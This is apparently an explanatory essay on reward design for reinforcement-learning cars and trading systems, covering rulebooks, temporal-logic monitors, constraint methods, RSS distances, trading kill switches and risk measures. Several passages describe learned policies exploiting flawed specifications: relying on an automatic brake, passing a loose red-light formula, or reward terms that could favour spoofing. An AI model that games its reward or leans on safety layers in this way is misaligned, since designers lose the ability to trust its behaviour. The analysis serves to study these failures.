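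Suppose a cyclist swerves around a pothole into a car's path. The road has a solid centre line and no oncoming traffic. The car has three options.

| Option | Speed at impact with the cyclist (m/s) | Distance over the solid line (m) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake in the lane | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Brake and cross the line | 0 | 1 | 4 |

If the rulebook ranks collisions above the solid line and the line above delay, the car compares impact speeds first. It chooses to cross the line because that option has the lowest impact speed, and the other two columns don't affect the choice. If a van were coming the other way, the risk of hitting it would also count under the collision rule, and the choice could change. A weighted sum also picks the right option here if the collision weight is large enough, but the rulebook doesn't need a weight.

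*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) lets one rule outrank another, but two rules can also be equally important or incomparable. A weighted sum corresponds to giving all the rules equal rank, and the opposite extreme is a strict ranking from first to last.

The same strict list works badly when there is no emergency. If the cyclist rides steadily at walking pace, the car stays behind for as long as the solid line lasts, since no delay can outweigh crossing it. If the car is stuck behind a broken-down van, it waits indefinitely. The designer has to write an exception into the rule or change the order in that situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, changes the order. In its example, making progress may outrank the rules about road layout for an ambulance on duty, so the ambulance can drive against the traffic for a while.

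Uncertainty makes strict ranking even more cautious. If the top rule is to minimise the probability of a collision, staying parked ranks above driving. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, in which a car gives up substantial progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and addresses it with a tolerance. If two actions differ by less than a set amount on a higher-ranked objective, the car treats them as equal on it and compares them on the next objective.

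One study trained cars in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights and ranked safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The comparison system combined the same objectives in a weighted sum.

| Traffic density | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, ranked | Successful crossings, weighted sum | Successful crossings, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 17.5% | 73.7% | 81.6% |
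| 0.75 | 47.2% | 31.4% | 51.3% | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 53.8% | 35.3% | 43.4% | 63.7% |

Ranking improved both safety and success, which is good evidence that the car was giving up safety for other objectives under the weighted sum. But a ranking guarantees little. Although safety had absolute priority up to the tolerance, the car still crashed in at least one attempt in six, presumably because it predicted the outcomes of its actions badly. Abouelazm and colleagues leave traffic lights to future work.

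### Writing traffic law in logic

A rule has to be precise before software can rank it or count violations of it. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. The symbol G means "always", F means "eventually", and ¬ means "not". A red-light rule could be

G(red → ¬cross)

which means that whenever the light is red, the car does not cross the stop line. Software translates the formula into a monitor, a small program that follows the drive and reports any violation. The monitor can have a memory, which some rules need. For a stop sign, it starts in a "has not stopped" state and switches to "has stopped" when the car comes to rest at the line. If the car crosses the line while the monitor is in the first state, that is a violation, whether or not anyone else is near.

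*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites two attempts to write real traffic law this way, one for motorways in 2020 and one for junctions in 2022.

A precise formula can still express the wrong rule. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the notation with G(intersection → F green), which means that whenever the car enters a junction, the light is green at that moment or later. A car that drives through a red light satisfies this formula because the light will eventually turn green. The formula is only an illustration, but if a designer used it as the red-light constraint, the car would not be penalized for running red lights.

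Precise rules can also be part of the reward instead of constraints. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), each traffic rule that applies to a plan scores 1 if the plan obeys it and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is the average of these scores plus a small bonus for the share of rules obeyed. If five rules apply and the plan breaks only the red-light rule, the average is still 0.6. Running the red light lowers the average less when more easy rules apply at the same time.

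### Constraints against penalties in driving tests

Zhang and colleagues combined temporal-logic monitors with the multiplier method and trained cars in CARLA. The version with a strict limit had a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.262 for training without constraints. A version with a looser limit had a collision rate of 0.170 and completed 24% of the route, compared with 1% for training without constraints.

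These results are weak support for constraints. Training lasted only 100,000 steps, and the car could barely drive, completing only a quarter of its route. Each method had only three runs, and for both constrained versions the spread in collision rates was more than three quarters of the average rate. The strict version's average violation cost was 0.25, far above its limit of 0.02. Its multiplier had reached only 0.03 by the end, so the penalty was probably far too small to enforce the limit. In the looser version, the multiplier ended at about zero because the car was already within its limit. The constraints covered violations such as collisions, leaving the lane and speeding, but not running traffic lights.

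A larger comparison, run in the driving simulator MetaDrive with traffic from recorded drives, produced results unfavorable to constraints. *SAFER* (2026) takes the figures below from earlier work by Sheng and colleagues. SAC and TD3 are standard learning algorithms, and the constrained versions adjust a multiplier during training.

| Method | Road completed | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 67.9% | 18.3% |
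| SAC, constrained (PID) | 24.8% | 21.3% |
| TD3 | 72.9% | 18.9% |
| TD3, constrained (basic multiplier) | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| TD3, constrained (PID) | 6.5% | 22.8% |

The constrained cars drove much shorter distances and crashed slightly more often. Per metre driven, the last of them crashed about 13 times as often as plain TD3. This looks more like a failure to learn than excessive caution. The methods were only baselines for newer systems, so nobody had much reason to tune them carefully.

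*SAFER* itself uses a fixed penalty. Its planner predicts the probability of a collision for each candidate plan and subtracts up to 50 points, about the whole return of a good plan. In CARLA, adding this term cut collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 km, and the car completed slightly more of its routes. So a fixed penalty can work fairly well, at least for an outcome as obvious as a collision.

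*DRIVE* (2025) reports mixed results on two sets of recorded traffic. A constrained method broke limits on speed and vehicle dynamics less often than the standard formulation on the first set (2.9% of the time versus 4.3%), but more often on the second (5.6% versus 5.3%).

The multiplier's tendency to overshoot could explain some of these disappointing results. According to *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), a basic multiplier method exceeded its limit about 90% of the time while training on one simulated car task and 47% of the time on another. The paper's own method reduced these figures to 50% and 21%. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports that a fast-growing multiplier made the training updates explode, and the resulting policies were unstable in tests with a vehicle. Both papers promote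 rival methods, and the second used a single random seed, but they describe the same problem as the red-light example. Violations during training do no harm in a simulator, but they would matter a great deal if a system learned on the road or in a live market.

A low violation count can also mean that the car hardly moved. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), no method completed even one stage of a simulated racing circuit, and cars that drove further had more violations, so the paper does not treat the lower counts as evidence of safety. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, which taught cars to drive at close to zero speed. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one traffic rule at a time in training to avoid having to weight the rules against each other, but it had to add a reward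 for progress because nothing else encouraged the car to reach its destination.

### Limits on what the car can do

All the methods so far influence what a policy learns, and a policy can learn badly. A limit outside the policy applies to its actions whatever it has learned. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* describes a safety layer that replaces the policy's proposed action with the closest action that satisfies the limit. If the policy proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the layer allows at most 0.5 m/s², the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s². However, this layer uses a learned estimate of how dangerous each action is, so the limit is only as reliable as that estimate.

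Another design limits the policy's choices in advance. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) let a policy choose among ready-made highway manoeuvres with safety and comfort limits built in. They argue that penalties become harder to manage as the number of limits grows, and that good penalties are hard to choose for manoeuvres lasting many time steps. In their simulations, a policy that chose its steering and speed manoeuvres separately did better than one that controlled the car directly.

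The best-known hand-written limit for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It defines a safe distance to the car in front:

safe distance = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ (2 b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_max)

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car accelerates at a for ρ seconds before it responds, then brakes at b_min or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

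Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), ρ is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or about 2.8 seconds of travel at that speed. If the gap gets any smaller, the rear car has to brake, whatever action its policy selects.

The guarantee depends on these assumptions. If the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, the last term disappears and the rear car needs 81.5 metres. The assumptions also determine whether the car can drive in ordinary traffic. Other drivers will keep pulling into a gap of 56.5 metres, and each time the car has to brake to restore it. If the designer assumes that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² or harder, the safe distance falls to about 36 metres. That distance fits traffic better but is unsafe on a wet road where the car can't brake that hard.

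RSS also has rules for cutting in, right of way and poor visibility. They all concern collisions, so the system needs a separate limit to make a car stop at a stop sign on an empty road.

### What the law asks designers to specify

IEEE 2846, from 2022, is the industry standard closest to RSS. It lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model has to make about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It doesn't set values for them, so two companies could both follow the standard and choose very different safe distances.

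Laws on automated vehicles mostly require them to obey traffic rules without saying how the software should represent those rules. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, sets minimum following distances and requires a system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles also requires compliance with local traffic rules.

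Two national laws come closer to specifying an objective. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This has the same form as the constraint at the start of this section, which limits the rate of violations, but the Act doesn't give a number for the limit d. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is more like a short rulebook. If harm is unavoidable, the car must give human life the highest priority, and it may not weigh people's lives by personal characteristics. A reward function that valued a child's life at twice an adult's would be illegal there.

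The German law also covers cases like the broken-down van, where a driverless car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The car must first put itself into a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping safely. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. This avoids having to write every exception in advance, but a fleet would need many supervisors if its cars required approval to pass every parked van.

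None of these laws requires a company to show a regulator its reward function. They regulate behaviour, which makes sense because a flawless reward function can still produce a bad policy. But this means a regulator has to find a missing penalty by testing the car in the situations where that penalty matters.

### Trading limits and kill switches

Trading law relies much more on limits outside the algorithm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to a market to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. Brokers must manage these controls directly and exclusively, so they can't leave them to a customer. The SEC found that Knight Capital had broken this rule.

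The EU equivalent, a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. After a strategy has been executed repeatedly a preset number of times, the system must shut it off until a staff member turns it back on. Firms also need a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders on every market. Real-time alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the triggering event.

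These limits work even if nobody knows what the algorithm is maximising. A cap on total exposure stops a program whose reward function lacks a risk penalty just as well as one with a software fault. But someone has to choose the limits, and a limit set too high does nothing, as Citigroup found in 2022.

Limits on single orders also don't stop spoofing, because each order in a spoofing sequence can be within every limit. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to run automated surveillance for market manipulation. This surveillance usually identifies manipulation only after the orders have reached the market.

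RTS 6 also requires firms to test that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". To test a learning system this way, a firm has to know what it intended and be able to tell why the system acts as it does. An annex to the AFM's report on machine learning lists the articles of RTS 6 that could be affected if a firm can't explain its models. The algorithms the AFM found in 2022 could take only a limited range of actions. The AFM singled out reinforcement learning for close monitoring, partly because a learning system that chooses its own actions has much more freedom.

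### Leaning on the limiter

A limit changes the conditions in which a policy learns, and the policy can come to depend on that limit. Suppose a car trains with an automatic brake that always prevents a collision. The car loses three seconds if it slows down early for a queue, but only one if it drives on until the brake takes over. As long as the reward has no term for using the automatic brake, the car learns to rely on it instead of slowing down early.

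A policy that always waits for the automatic brake removes a layer of protection. Suppose a careful policy fails to brake in one dangerous situation in 1,000, and the automatic brake also fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together in one dangerous situation in a million. The policy that waits for the brake crashes in one in 1,000. If both systems use the same camera, their failures are probably not independent, and even the careful policy would crash more often than once in a million.

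A limiter may not make up for a bad policy. Zhang and colleagues tested a car with a limiter that replaced unsafe actions with safe ones, such as hard braking. The car had the highest collision rate in their comparison, 0.408, and completed only 1% of the route.

A trading system can depend on a limit in the same way without any training on it. A risk-neutral trader with a favourable bet stakes as much as the rules allow. Suppose a firm expects positions of about $2 million and sets a limit of $10 million as an emergency backstop against software faults. A system rewarded only for profit will hold $10 million whenever it expects a gain larger than its trading costs. The limit then determines how much risk the firm takes, and losses on a bad day are five times what the firm had planned for.

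Designers can discourage this by penalizing the policy for every intervention, or by counting interventions as violations and limiting their rate. They can also record how often the limiter acts. If a car's emergency brake operates every day, or a trading program is usually at its position limit, the reward is probably missing something, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

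## Risk terms in trading rewards

A position limit caps how much a trading system can hold, but it doesn't discourage the system from taking risks below the cap. Designers can do that by including a measure of risk in the reward, usually variance, the Sharpe ratio, drawdown or the average of the worst outcomes, though each of these can miss a serious danger.

### Four measures of risk

A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of how widely returns spread around their average:

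reward = average return − λ × variance

Penalizing variance also penalizes unusually high returns. Suppose one strategy earns 1% every month, and another earns either 1% or 5% with equal probability. The second never does worse than the first, but its average is 3 and its variance is 4, so with λ at 0.6 it scores 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6, while the first scores 1.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the interest rate, divided by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). It describes a whole series of returns, whereas a learning system needs a reward at every step. The differential Sharpe ratio therefore rewards each return for its effect on a running Sharpe ratio. In the version that Abbade and Costa (2026) use in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, it is

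reward = z − ½ S z²

Here z is how many standard deviations the latest return lies above the running average, and S is the running ratio. If S is 0.5, a return two standard deviations above average gives a reward of 1, the highest possible. A return five standard deviations above average gives −1.25, so the reward function penalizes an exceptional gain. A ratio of 0.5 would be extraordinary for daily returns but not for monthly ones, so this penalty matters mostly for strategies with very smooth gains.

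Drawdown is the fall from the highest value so far. A portfolio that rises to $120 and then drops to $90 has a drawdown of 25%. Some rewards penalise the drawdown at every step, and others only its increases. Abbade and Costa subtract

penalty = η × (increase in drawdown)²

Because the penalty squares each day's increase in drawdown, it is much smaller for a gradual decline than for a sudden drop. An increase of 10 percentage points in one day gives a penalty of η × 0.01, while an increase of one point a day for ten days gives a total of η × 0.001.

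Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of days:

CVaR = E[return, given that it is among the worst 5%]

A designer can add a multiple of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst returns, to the overall average return. CVaR is usually negative, and it doesn't depend on the order of returns. Five daily losses of 4% in a row shrink a portfolio by 18%, whereas the same losses with full recoveries in between never produce a drawdown above 4%. The CVaR of daily returns is the same in both cases.

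### A loss that hasn't happened yet

Suppose a strategy gains 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 60% in the other. Its true average return is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 60 = 0.39% a month. The chance that a five-year sample contains no loss is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

| Monthly measure | True value | Five years with no loss | Five years with one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.39% | 1.00% | −0.02% |
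| Standard deviation | 6.1% | 0 | 7.8% |
| Average of the worst 5% | −11.2% | +1.0% | −19.3% |
| Largest drawdown | At least 60% eventually | 0 | 60% |

In the sample with no loss, every risk penalty is zero except CVaR, which adds to the reward. Increasing the weight λ doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero. Training for longer on the same five years doesn't help either. The designer would need about 25 years of data for a 95% chance of including at least one loss, or a simulator that someone has thought to build such losses into.

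Variance can mislead even if the designer knows its true value. A strategy that gains 6.5% or loses 5.7% each month with equal probability has almost the same average return and variance as this one, which can lose 60% in a month. A variance penalty therefore rates the two about equal.

### How to game a Sharpe ratio

Fund managers discovered strategies of this kind long before learning systems could. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives the strategy with the highest expected Sharpe ratio for a manager with no skill. The manager sells options that pay the buyer only if the market moves a long way. This brings in steady income but gives up the largest gains and exposes the fund to rare, very large losses. A manager who can also adjust the portfolio over time maximizes the expected ratio by borrowing more after a poor start.

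Their real example closely resembles the 1%-a-month strategy. Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, boasted in 1998 that it had the industry's highest Sharpe ratio. Its manager reportedly promised 1 to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. The fund had apparently sold options that insured others against a fall in US shares. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

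The Sharpe ratio can also make excellent strategies look ordinary. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined analysts who always know which half of the firms in each industry will do better. Each analyst would typically earn about 64% a year and never have a losing year, yet a fund that combined all the industries would have a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because the size of the gains varies. If the fund threw away the part of each gain that exceeded its smallest gain, its returns would stop varying and the ratio would become infinite.

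Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, written with Goetzmann and Matthew Spiegel, show that gaming can substantially inflate popular measures even when trading is expensive. They propose a measure that managers can't game in this way:

Θ = ln(average of [(1 + r) ÷ (1 + interest rate)]^(1 − ρ)) ÷ ((1 − ρ) × Δt)

Here r is the return in each period, Δt is the length of a period in years, and ρ sets how heavily the measure weights losses relative to gains. Θ is the steady yearly return above the interest rate that an investor with that attitude to risk would find as good as the actual returns.

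With ρ at 3 and no interest, maximising Θ is equivalent to maximising the sum of −(1 + r)⁻² over the periods. A month in cash scores −1, a 1% gain scores −0.98 and a 60% loss scores −6.25, so one loss cancels about 266 gains. The strategy has only 99 gains for each loss, so it scores worse than cash and about the same as a certain loss of 18% a year. As ρ approaches 1, the measure approaches the average logarithmic growth used in the Kelly criterion, and the strategy scores slightly better than cash.

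Because this sum has one term per step, a designer could use it directly as a reward. The measure removes the incentive to disguise risk by reshaping returns, but it can't account for losses that are missing from the data. In a five-year sample without a loss, it rates the strategy as equal to a guaranteed gain of about 13% a year.

### A penalty that grows with market stress

None of the trading systems tested in the 2026 papers below uses that measure. Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, trained a system to decide how much of its capital to hold in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The reward subtracts each increase in drawdown multiplied by

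λ = 0.05 × (1 + 0.5 × v)

Here v is the number of standard deviations by which the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, exceeds its one-year average, limited to between −3 and 3. A new 1% fall adds a penalty of 0.05% in normal conditions and at most 0.125% in a crisis. The penalty reaches zero when the VIX is two standard deviations below average, in the calm markets where a strategy with rare losses looks safest.

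A fixed trading rule has much more influence than the drawdown penalty. Its target holdings are smaller in falling or volatile markets, and it directly sets 60% of every position. The reward also subtracts a penalty for departing from the rule. This penalty is 0.32% a day for holding 40% more of the capital in SPY than the rule's target, the same as the drawdown penalty for a 6.4% fall in normal conditions.

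Duong and Huynh trained on data from 2010–2017, chose settings on data from 2018–2019 and tested on data from 2020–2022, with trading costs of 0.1%. PPO and SAC in the table are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Method | Return, main run | Largest drawdown, main run | Return, five-run average | Largest drawdown, five-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 17.6% | 34.1% | 17.6% | 34.1% |
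| PPO, profit only | 17.6% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% |
| PPO, variance penalty | 13.6% | 23.7% | −11.3% | 22.6% |
| PPO, fixed drawdown penalty | 5.9% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 35.5% |
| SAC, profit only | 17.6% | 34.1% | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| Stress-scaled penalty and rule | 27.6% | 18.5% | 27.3% | 18.8% |

The full system beat buy and hold on both return and drawdown in a period it hadn't trained on. But no experiment removed only the stress-scaled penalty, and the rule more likely explains the improvement. On funds that track the Nasdaq-100 and the Dow, the full system also beat buy and hold, while the fixed drawdown penalty matched buy and hold exactly.

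SAC's average drawdown of 4.7% over the five runs is inconsistent with its result in the main run. The five runs include the main run's random seed, with which SAC had a drawdown of 34.1%. That drawdown alone would put the average at 6.8% or more, so something other than the seed must have changed between the two sets of runs. If the five-run figures are right, the smallest drawdowns came from a system with no risk term.

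The full system also trades a lot, about 51 times its capital over the three years. Costs of roughly 0.26% per trade would eliminate its advantage in return over buy and hold. SPY is very cheap to trade, so actual costs would be below that level.

### When the penalty doesn't help

In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, Yerra and Allam (2026) tested a system that traded 30 Nasdaq-100 stocks and whose reward subtracted the squared drawdown at every step. In 2019–2023, after the period covered by its training data, the system returned 190% with a largest drawdown of 42.5%. Holding equal amounts of the same stocks returned 244% with a largest drawdown of 36.7%. The system trailed this equal-weight portfolio at every trading cost they tested, from 0.05% to 2%.

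It did worst in the periods when caution was most important. In March and April 2020 it lost 9.8% while the equal holding gained 2.5%, and in 2022 it lost 38.9% while the equal holding lost 29.0%. Its average loss on its worst 5% of days was also slightly larger, at 4.2% compared with 4.0% for the equal holding.

The size of the penalty doesn't explain this. In the printed formula, a 1% gain adds 0.000001 to the reward and a 10% drawdown subtracts 0.001 every day, so the best policy would be to stay almost entirely in cash. Either training failed or the code differed from the formula. If the code measured gains in dollars, for example, a 1% gain on a $1 million account would add 1, and the drawdown penalty would be too small to matter.

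### Eleven terms for currency trading

In *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, Saidd (2026) trained a system to trade euros against dollars. The full reward combines profit after costs with ten smaller terms, including penalties for volatility, drawdown, frequent trading, heavy borrowing and adding to losing positions. Saidd tested seven versions of the reward, from profit alone to all eleven terms.

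Rewarding profit alone produced a return of 27.8% with a drawdown of 10.5%, while the full reward produced a return of 57.1% with a drawdown of 2.3%. The versions in between produced returns from 12.2% to 43.2%, and adding terms sometimes made the result worse. All these figures include trading costs, but they come from the training data and a single random seed. Saidd set aside the prices from 2025 but didn't use them, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement would hold in an unseen period.

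The full-reward system added to losing positions more than the profit-only system did, with an average depth of 0.169 against 0.121, even though the reward penalises this more heavily than adding to winning positions. This is worrying because adding to losing positions tends to produce many small gains and an occasional enormous loss. The penalty for a forced liquidation may also be weaker than its weight of 2 suggests. Saidd limits the total reward for each step to between −1 and 1, so about half of the penalty probably has no effect.

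### Risk rules chosen by a language model

The strongest results on unseen data come from Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *GIFT* (2026). A language model picks two to four of seven risk rules, such as penalties for drawdown, concentration or frequent trading, and designs extra inputs for the trading system. They tested the system on six groups of five stocks in six periods between 2020 and 2023, with trading costs of 0.1%. It beat ordinary PPO in 160 of 180 comparisons of return, drawdown and risk-adjusted return. On one mixed group in the first half of 2022, it lost 13.6% with a drawdown of 21.2%, while ordinary PPO lost 32.7% with a drawdown of 36.0%.

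Removing the risk rules and the language model's other reward term increased the largest drawdown by about three percentage points on average. It also raised the return in four of the six periods, which suggests that these terms sacrifice some profit for safety. However, most of the average difference in drawdown came from one period, late 2022.

The gains are less certain than the 160 wins suggest. Each test lasted only about three months, and the system won 65 of 90 comparisons when run with three other random seeds. XGBoost, a conventional forecasting method, had a smaller average drawdown than the system in all six groups, though a lower Sharpe ratio.

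Wu and colleagues also chose between the language model's designs by their Sharpe ratio on past data. For early 2022, they chose a design with a slightly higher ratio than an earlier one (1.39 versus 1.36) but a much larger drawdown (45.5% versus 36.1%).

Their flat trading cost also ignores how a large order moves the price. Abbade and Costa tested the effect of this on systems with the differential Sharpe reward and a drawdown penalty. With a flat cost of 0.1%, their best system returned 34% on unseen data, but it returned 25% when costs grew with the size of the order. A fund holding similar stocks returned 19%, so the system's lead fell from 15 percentage points to 6. Another algorithm improved from 24% to 30% under the more realistic costs, so testing with a flat cost can lead to choosing the wrong algorithm.

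### Harm to other people

All these terms protect the trader's own capital, and none penalises harm to the market or a breach of its rules. Saidd's reward has a "constraint-violation penalty", but it covers invalid orders and orders the account can't support, not spoofing. Abbade and Costa penalise the system for moving prices, but they count only what the movement costs the system itself, not what other traders lose.

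A risk term may discourage manipulation that sometimes causes the manipulator large losses. But if spoofing brings in small, reliable profits, its returns have low variance, little drawdown and a high Sharpe ratio, so a risk-adjusted reward could favour it over honest trading. Preventing that requires a separate term, such as one based on the spoofing detector in Byrd's experiment.

Protecting one trader can also endanger others. Duong and Huynh's system held 88% of its capital in SPY on average when the VIX was low and 43% when it was high. If many large firms used similar rules, they would all sell as volatility rose, pushing prices down and volatility up. Yerra and Allam warn that automated trading can amplify losses through such feedback loops. A test on historical prices can't reveal this, because those prices don't respond to the system's own sales.
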